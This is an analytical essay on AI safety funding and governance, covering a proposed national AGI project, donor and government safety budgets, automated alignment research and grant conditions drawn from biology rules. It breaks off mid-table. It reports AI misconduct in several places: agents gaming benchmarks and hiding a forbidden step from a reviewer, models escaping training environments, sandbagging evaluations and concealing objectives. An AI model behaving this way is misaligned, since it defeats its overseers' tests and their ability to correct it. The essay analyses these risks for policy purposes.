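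The comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo are weakest on competition, because no company sold atomic bombs in 1942 or trips to the Moon in 1961. A government that started a general AI project now would have to outspend, buy or shut out an existing industry. Four companies together planned capital spending for 2026 of more than two and a half times the full cost of Apollo in today's money. The earlier projects mainly brought money and speed to a neglected problem, and AI already has plenty of both. A government could add authority, such as the power to stop work at every American developer at once.

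### Seven safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out what would reduce the risks if the US centralised AI development, but does not say whether it should. She held semi-structured interviews (prepared questions with room for follow-up) with experts in AI safety and governance, and looked for working precedents in government and industry.

| Feature | What it would do | Precedent |
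|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Send news of dangerous abilities to the project's leaders and protect staff who disagree | CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee stop a training run | The cord with which Toyota workers can halt a production line |
| Independent board | Approve or refuse major training runs and uses of a model | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
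| Audit and risk monitoring | Check safety practices, and separately estimate the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general for particular programmes |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | A joint US-Soviet experiment on monitoring nuclear tests in 1988 |
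| Plan for automated research | Limit how far AI may speed up its own development | None |

Suppose a junior engineer notices that a model seems to be trying to break out of its training environment. She tells a designated colleague, who stops the run at once. Within an hour she has to justify the decision to the compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board decides whether to resume the run. Allowing a run to be stopped before the decision is justified creates some risk of sabotage, but it is meant to keep junior employees from staying silent out of fear.

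The precedents show that organisations can run systems like these. CRITIC, for example, cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. But AI evaluators have nothing like the decades of experience that a nuclear regulator can use to decide whether a reactor is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may be unable to prove that very advanced models are safe before it can train them, so it should expect to pause. A government that had set up the project to beat China would find a pause very hard to accept.

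The board is the most important feature and probably the most fragile. Under the nuclear precedents, the president would nominate its members, the Senate would confirm them, and Congress would give their decisions legal force. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that the Senate, in its draft NSF budget, expressed alarm at the recent dismissal of the entire National Science Board, whose members the president appoints to oversee NSF. The board of an AGI project would need stronger legal protection than the National Science Board had, and it would be blocking something the president wanted far more.

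Her paper only briefly discusses the danger that officials might use a powerful AI to seize or keep power. It recommends planning for an attempted coup inside the project, but leaves the wider problem to others. This is a large gap, because one of the few protections today is that no developer has the only leading model, and a single project would remove it.

### Fewer racers or a bigger race?

The case for centralising depends on how rivals react. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five American companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next few years. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. A single national project with a 3% chance would be much safer. But if that project provokes China into a crash programme that it would not otherwise have started, and that programme has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 9.8%.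 Even a modest foreign reaction could therefore cancel a large reduction in domestic risk.

If China has already decided to race, American restraint would not prevent the Chinese programme. An alliance might then be better than a national project, since it would bring in more of the world's chipmaking and be less likely to launch a surprise attack. Intelligence about what China is doing is therefore very valuable. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to separate the people who gather it from those who build AGI, so that the builders cannot exaggerate a threat to win more funding.

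The value of closer oversight also depends on who provides it. The Straits Times reports that Trump has dismissed worries about AI safety as a hoax and said that tougher rules would mean losing the race to China. A national project started in 2026 would have answered to him. A future president might be more cautious, but the project would outlast that president too and could pass to a less cautious one. Competition between several companies is a poor substitute for good regulation, but a government can regulate companies more easily than it can restrain itself.

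On present evidence, the US should not build general AI as a single national project. The science of controlling such systems is too immature, the industry already has more money than it needs to move fast, and nobody has worked out who would oversee the people running the project. This conclusion could change if companies proved unable to protect their models from theft, or if a credible treaty required countries to carry out all dangerous training at a few supervised sites.

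Governments can adopt most of the seven features without taking over the industry, and verification is the clearest candidate. Hastings-Woodhouse would put verification work in a national laboratory outside the main project, where staff would need less strict clearances and could cooperate with other countries. They might, for instance, develop chips designed not to work in a forbidden training run. One group of researchers thinks convincing prototypes would take about 18 months, while the RAND Corporation expects several years before such chips could be in use. A government that may want a treaty in 2030 would therefore have to start funding this research well before anyone agrees to negotiate.

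## How much is spent on safety research, and how much would be enough?

Research on chips that could verify compliance with a treaty is safety research by almost any definition. Other work is harder to classify, such as stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, getting it to refuse requests for help with weapons, or guarding a finished model against theft. People who estimate safety spending disagree about which of these to count, which is one reason nobody has a reliable total.

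Work on product reliability makes spending on safety research hardest to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten ways a model can misbehave. These include deception and power seeking, but also hallucination (making claims that the model's source doesn't support) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document or web page). Customers complain about hallucinations and fear prompt injection, so a developer that cared only about sales would still work on both. Deception may do no visible damage until a model is capable enough for it to matter. A sponsor needs to know how much is spent on research that developers have little commercial reason to do. Such research is probably a small part of what companies call safety.

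None of the leading developers appears to publish a safety budget, so outsiders have counted publications instead. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that the count missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. Worse, developers keep most of their research on making models more capable secret, so outsiders can't work out what share of all research is on safety.

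Counting staff is no easier. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred. A headcount also leaves out computing, often the largest cost. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on what they do, not on their budgets. Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, but the grades can't be converted into spending figures.

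### What donors give

Figures for philanthropy are better, because many foundations publish their grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives the following estimates.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Main uncertainty about 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Some grants cover two or three years |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No published list of recipients |
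| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | The target comes from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Includes other causes, such as animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | It had raised just over $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | The fund may still revise its grants |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Some pass on money from the larger ones |
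| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The total for 2026 is too high because it counts some money twice and includes several hoped-for amounts. A stricter count comes to about $1.25 billion: Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the $130 million that the OpenAI Foundation said in June it was finalising, the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended, and the $60 million that Astralis had raised. Even on that count, donations have roughly doubled in a year.

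Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the foundation's commitments to AI safety, security and training at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Manifund got a higher figure for 2025 by adding up two of the foundation's public grant lists, so estimates differ even for a single funder. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million.

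Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. Money committed in 2026 will therefore pay for work until about 2029, and actual spending this year must be well below $1 billion.

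The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, started a safety fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. According to Manifund, the fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

### What governments give

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund had more than £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant was at most about £450,000. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic and the Canadian research institute CIFAR also contributed.

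The companies are paying for research that might find fault with their own products, and the institute that runs the fund also tests their models. Pooling the money makes it hard for any company to steer its share to friendly researchers. But a company can decline to contribute next time, so the project would be more secure if the government could replace that company's money.

The equivalent American body is much weaker. President Biden's administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and is the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts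 the figure at about $15 million a year because it includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, to be spent over two years.

The same think tank estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, told a hearing in January that it probably needs close to $100 million, FedScoop reported. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before the releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which made large automated cyberattacks a more immediate worry.

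More money alone wouldn't fix CAISSI. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By early November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but those ties could also let officials suppress an inconvenient result. If the centre publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether that has happened.

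The US government also funds university research through AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation. It offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI models. Manifund lists AI Forge among the funders it left out of its totals.

Four American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, or about $72,500 for every dollar in CAISSI's budget. This ratio doesn't measure neglect very well. Most of the $725 billion buys buildings and machines that will last for years, and many of them will serve ordinary customers. CAISSI is also a small part of safety spending, and the cost of testing a model doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of the data centre that houses it. The British institute is a fairer comparison, since it does similar work. The Institute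 for Progress calculates that CAISSI would have $850 million a year if the US spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

### Three proposed targets

In about 2017 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch estimated that the world was spending $9 million a year on preparing for human-level AI. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP*, he asked whether it would be unreasonable for people to put 1%, or even 0.1%, of their effort into thinking about machines that would replace them as the most intelligent beings on the planet. By the World Bank's latest figure, 0.1% of world output is $118 billion a year, more than 60 times what Manifund expects donors to give in 2026. Critch's percentages reflect an intuition about proportion, and he noted that he was not calling for undirected spending.

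Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues proposed a more practical target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They didn't derive the figure from the cost of solving particular problems.

How much a developer must spend under the rule depends almost entirely on how safety is defined. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $12 billion, so its target is $4 billion. It spends $1.5 billion on making answers reliable, $1 billion on protecting its models from theft, $700 million on blocking misuse and $300 million on studying deception and loss of control. If all of this counts as safety, the developer needs to spend another $500 million. If only the work on deception and loss of control counts, it needs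 to spend another $3.7 billion. Under the broad definition, a developer could comply mainly by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

Anthropic was spending nearly $23 billion a year on research and administration in the first half of 2026. A third of that would be about $7.6 billion, four times Manifund's total for all donors.

In *Introducing Superalignment*, in July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the work, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

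OpenAI's promise covered only 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023, so safety research's guaranteed share of the total would have shrunk as capacity grew, even if the company had kept the promise. If a developer's capacity triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 1% of the total after three years. A target that is meant to last has to apply to current capacity, and someone outside the company has to be able to check it.

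None of these targets specifies what the money would achieve. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. An extra $1 billion a year is then worth spending if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 0.01 percentage points. Because the required reduction is so small, the case for spending more depends mainly on whether additional money can buy useful research at all.

### What limits useful spending

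Funders most often cite a shortage of people as the limit. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on its growth. It is now paying to enlarge the field, including $50 million in two-year funding for Kairos, which brings newcomers into AI safety.

Small projects still seem to be short of money. Manifund describes a 2026 round that received 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91, and shared $1 million among 33 projects. A fund for research on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down) supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The scarce people are probably those who can lead a large team or judge which ideas deserve support, and training them takes years.

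Raising salaries attracts some experienced people, but it also makes spending figures misleading. If competition from developers doubled every safety researcher's pay, spending on salaries would double without producing any more research. Some of the recent growth in budgets must have gone to higher salaries, since Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to pay more.

Access to models also limits safety research. Outsiders can study smaller models that anyone may download, but each developer decides who can study its best unreleased models. More grants don't give outsiders that access, although donated computing helps with research on open models. Nvidia has promised computing it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in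 which developers inspect one another's security.

Keeping safety research independent of its funders is also difficult. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares, so research that led to a long delay at OpenAI would make the foundation poorer. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, which includes model safety. These ties don't mean that the foundation's grants are bad, but outsiders could judge them more easily if it published a list. As of 1 November, it hadn't named the recipients of the $130 million it described in June.

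Some donors have tried to remove such conflicts. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it doesn't profit from policies it supports. But Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected donations in 2026, and Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Researchers whose ideas don't appeal to his advisers have few other funders to approach.

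Donors with Anthropic shares may eventually become as important. If the company's founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their stakes, they will donate shares worth about $113 billion at the November offering price. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says the pledges are not binding. It also reports that Anthropic has issued about 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary. At the final offering price of $83 a share, those shares are worth about $70 billion. A twentieth of the founders' pledged shares would provide $5.6 billion for safety research. That would reduce the field's dependence on one couple, but much of its funding would then depend on the success of a company it is supposed to scrutinise.

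### Can computing capacity buy safety research?

If AI models can do safety research, a shortage of human researchers matters less. Chen and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, tested whether they can, using agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of the ten failures they studied, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tried them out and read one another's results. They had up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

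Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmark scores using the geometric mean, which gives a lower result when the scores are uneven. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate check rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

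The agents improved the models on all ten failures. For all ten, their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents didn't know about. The improvements mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting new groups of agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

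The comparison is unfair to the human researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test an idea and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well that method works. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.13 better than it was.

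The agents' price advantage is also smaller than the gap in hourly rates. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, not counting the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The agents' main advantage was that they tried far more methods for the money.

The agents also cheated occasionally. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% of them, or about 38, though the monitors may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

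Mistakes would be much harder to catch in research without a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research involve vague questions and work that people cannot easily check. Even if they were trying to help, automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this problem, so their results do little to resolve it.

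People still had to choose the ten failures and validate the benchmarks, work similar to evaluation design, which METR found models did badly. If people spend 60% of a project's time defining the problem and checking the answer, automating everything else can cut the total time by at most 40%.

Automated researchers can therefore already turn computing capacity into some safety research, mainly on failures that someone has learned to measure. This strengthens the case for giving safety teams a share of a developer's computing capacity as well as salaries. It also makes good benchmarks more valuable, because many automated researchers can now use the same one. A nonprofit or university could build those benchmarks without training a leading model.

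### Paying for a different kind of AI

Most of this money goes toward making the current kind of model safer. Bengio thinks some should go to systems that don't pursue goals. He and his colleagues described one, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). That June he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

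A Scientist AI would have two parts. One would propose theories that explain the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The other would combine all the theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would be a tool for understanding the world, with no goals of its own.

The Scientist AI could also act as a guard for an ordinary AI agent. Suppose an agent tries to change the software that runs a power station, and the Scientist AI has three theories about what would happen.

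| Theory | Chance that it is true | Chance of serious harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.32% |

If the operator's limit is 1%, the guard blocks the change. A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would have allowed it.

The method works only if the probabilities are about right, and they are most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The system might also not stay passive. A user could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer and ask again. This would turn the system into an agent, with a human or a simple program doing the acting. Customers already pay for agents, so a company with a working Scientist AI would be tempted to do this itself.

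Weak commercial demand is a good reason for donors to fund the idea, provided they treat it as a long shot. LawZero's initial $30 million, less than a fifth of the grant to Resolution, can pay for prototypes and early tests but not for training a system on the scale of Claude. If the prototypes work, LawZero will need backing from a government or from one of the companies whose approach it was set up to avoid.

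## Can sponsors make safety a condition of their money?

Sponsors can make safety a condition of funding, as they have in American biology for fifty years. Such a condition binds researchers who need the money but has little effect on a company like Anthropic, which can raise $100 billion elsewhere. The biology rules are therefore a better model for university grants than for deals with the leading developers.

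### How the recombinant DNA rules worked

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different species and grows the result in a living cell, often the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to give *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but as far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it.

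The voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. They were setting rules for their own work, and they left biological weapons off the agenda.

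The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US sponsor of medical research, turned the agreement into binding guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of containment, from an ordinary bench to a sealed suite with airlocks. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria. For one category, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

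A researcher planning recombinant DNA work first proposed a level of containment. A committee at the university checked the laboratory and the staff's training, and NIH reviewed the plan before the work began. If someone broke the rules, NIH could withdraw money from that project and from other recombinant DNA research at the same university, so colleagues and administrators had a reason to keep watch. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, for example, lost federal grants in 1981 after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the approvals he needed.

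NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and 1980 as evidence came in, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no advance approval from the agency. Infectious disease specialists at a 1977 workshop had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH then exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH could relax the rules with some confidence because it had paid for experiments that tested whether they were necessary.

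Privately funded work was the main gap. Members of Congress proposed several bills in 1977 that would have covered companies, but none passed. NIH instead invited companies to submit their plans voluntarily, and some did. Eli Lilly, for example, asked for permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in batches of more than ten litres. Companies had good reason to cooperate, since an accident could have revived the bills. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, however, made the NIH guidelines law in February 1977 for every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the research.

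NIH closed part of the gap by regulating institutions as well as projects. Since 1978, a university that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research has had to apply NIH's guidelines to all such research on its premises, including work a company pays for. A draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the guidelines, cover other biological hazards such as natural germs and toxins, and apply to any institution that receives any NIH funding.

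### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The pathogen rules have been much less stable. In 2011 two groups with NIH funding altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The government issued its first policy on such research in 2012, and in 2014 it stopped new funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted that pause and introduced a special review in 2017, then rewrote the rules in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump suspended the most dangerous work again and ordered a new policy.

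The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines or bringing back an extinct one. Research that only might have such an effect can still receive federal money if it passes several checks.

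The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal might fall under the policy. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single independent federal body then has about 90 days to recommend whether to fund the project. If the work later appears to fall under the ban, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

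Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. A false statement about compliance can then violate the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times what the government lost.

Some scientists think the definitions are too vague. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, fears that the policy could turn out too lenient or too strict. Of 40 projects that the government paused in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, sees the broad wording as a strength. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he argues that no list could cover everything researchers might produce. Both points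 are reasonable, but a researcher who could lose five years of funding over a vague definition will probably avoid some useful work as well as dangerous work.

The new policy still has little power over private money. Institutions with federal life-science funding must report dangerous work that others pay for. The policy strongly encourages everyone else to set up similar checks but does not require them. According to a footnote, a complete ban would need new legislation. The policy also permits purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. A White House office will monitor how AI and biology are combining.

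### The genome project's fixed share

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, was funded on a different condition, that part of the money go to research on ethical, legal and social questions. NIH reserved about 3% of its genome budget for this research, and Congress set a minimum of 5% in 1993. Because the share applied to each year's budget, the amount grew with the project, unlike the computing that OpenAI promised its safety team in 2023.

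The money paid for research on subjects such as genetic privacy and discrimination, and some of that research informed a 2008 law that bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. But those researchers had no power to change or delay the sequencing, and the law came five years after the project finished. Reserving a fixed share of funding is therefore a good way to support safety research, but it would do little to stop a dangerous experiment.

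### Terms for a grant toward general AI

A sponsor of general AI research would do better to require extra precautions once a model reaches a fixed level of ability than to ban work that makes models more capable. Making models more capable is the purpose of the research, so a ban would cover nearly all of it. In biology, a sponsor can ban work intended to make germs more dangerous and leave most of the field alone, because few biologists set out to do that.

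| | Pathogen policy | Possible terms for an AI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A real chance of making a pathogen more dangerous | A score above a fixed limit on tests of hacking, help with biological weapons or unsupervised AI research |
| Testing | The researcher and a local committee assess the risk, and a federal body reviews it | The team tests the model at set points during training, and an outside evaluator repeats the tests |
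| Reporting | Within 24 hours if the work may fall under the ban | Within 24 hours of passing a limit or losing control of a model |
| Power to stop | The researcher must halt, and the agency can cut off the money | The team, the evaluator or the computing centre can stop the run, but only an independent panel can restart it |
| Penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | No penalty for an honest report; repayment and up to five years' ineligibility for hiding a result |

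The limits should be slightly above the scores of the best model that anyone can download, because below that level a grant adds little to what the public can already do. A limit on computing power alone would miss many projects, because a team can add a dangerous skill to a downloaded model fairly cheaply.

Suppose a university team wins 2 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer to retrain an open model so that it keeps learning as it works. At $2 an hour, the grant is worth $4 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the grant pays for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1/35 of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's frontier-model law starts to apply. The sponsor copies the genome project by reserving 5% of the hours, or 100,000, for the outside evaluator.

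The best downloadable model completes 15% of a set of hacking tasks, and the grant's limit is 20%. After 1.2 million hours of computing time, the team's model completes 24%. The team stops the run and tells the sponsor the same day. The computing centre prevents anyone from copying the model, which is still on its machines. The evaluator repeats the test and gets 23%. Within 30 days, the panel lets the team continue on a network with no internet connection, provided it doesn't release the model. The team still has 700,000 hours of computing time, and the sponsor covers its salaries for the month it lost.

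If the team had hidden the result and used another 400,000 hours, it would have to repay $800,000 and could get no new grants for up to five years. If it normally wins $1 million a year, getting caught would cost it $5.8 million with a full five-year ban. Suppose that reporting costs the team $600,000 on average, because the panel sometimes ends a project. Hiding the result would then cost more on average than reporting it if the chance of discovery is above about 10%. The federal pathogen body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers deny that their work is risky. If the AI sponsor audited a quarter of its grants and caught half of the concealed results among them, the chance of discovery would be 12.5%. Covering salaries during a pause would reduce the cost of reporting, so fewer audits would be needed.

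Computing time is better suited to safety conditions than cash. A computing centre can stop a run and keep the model on its own disks, while a foundation that has already paid has to ask for the model and may not get it.

The tests are the weakest part, because a model that deliberately did badly on them would not trigger any of the sponsor's conditions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The sponsor should therefore pay some researchers to try to beat the tests, much as NIH paid for experiments on whether its containment rules were necessary.

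### Whom would the condition reach?

The federal government pays for more than half of the research at American universities, so a university would find its terms very hard to refuse. Anthropic could refuse them more easily, because federal contracts reportedly bring in less than 1% of its revenue. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Even if the Pentagon had paid all of it in one year, it would equal about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the Genesis Mission, the companies are giving computing to the government.

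A grant condition can still be useful, because developers may later adopt new approaches from university research, and people trained under such rules go on to work for companies. But the condition would not bind the developers that made the most capable models of 2026. To influence those developers, a government needs control over something they can't easily replace.

A government that leases land to a data centre can write safety terms into the lease. President Biden ordered this in January 2025 for AI data centres on federal sites, whose tenants would have had to help evaluate the security risks of models they developed there. Trump revoked the order that July. Permits are less flexible, because American courts generally expect a permit's conditions to relate to the problem the permit addresses. A county can limit a power plant's noise and smoke, but would struggle to justify requiring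 a hacking test for AI models on those grounds. Developers can also build on private land in another state.

Few companies make advanced chips, and a developer cannot train a leading model without them. But companies that sell chips or computing have little reason to impose safety conditions themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available. SpaceX would lose that income if it cut Anthropic off over a failed safety test. It also owns a rival developer, so nobody could be sure that safety was the real reason. A government could set the condition instead. The US can already do so for foreign buyers through export licences, but would probably need a new law for American buyers.

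Export law can also stop a product that is already on sale. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company took both offline. A software executive says in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that switching the models off for everyone was the only way to comply in time. No grant condition could have had this effect on Anthropic. But an order issued at short notice leaves developers with no test to pass beforehand, so it does little to encourage careful preparation.

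Many banks have followed the Equator Principles since 2003. Under these voluntary rules, a company that borrows for a large project such as a dam or pipeline must promise in the loan contract to carry out an environmental and social plan. Banks that lend for AI data centres could require a similar promise about outside testing. They would hesitate to declare a default if the borrower broke that promise, because a default also hurts the bank, so a higher interest rate is an easier penalty to enforce.

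Anthropic's convertible notes with Broadcom already tie interest to revenue targets, and missing those targets could increase the interest by up to $1.68 billion a year. If failing to complete safety tests raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point, it would add at most $105 million a year, a sixteenth as much. A safety clause would need a much larger penalty to compete with the pressure to sell.

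Investors have the most influence before they buy. They could make outside evaluation a condition of a funding round, and Anthropic has already agreed to that. A slowdown would be much harder to obtain. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Insurers often require precautions from their customers, but they can't do this for risks they refuse to cover. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

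### When the government wants fewer limits

All these proposals assume that whoever provides the money wants more caution than the developer does. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted less caution than Anthropic did, and asked for access to Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

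After the talks failed in February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and on 3 March he issued formal decisions under two laws. These let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, which affects far more of Anthropic's business than the original contract did.

Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court and got opposite results.

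| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
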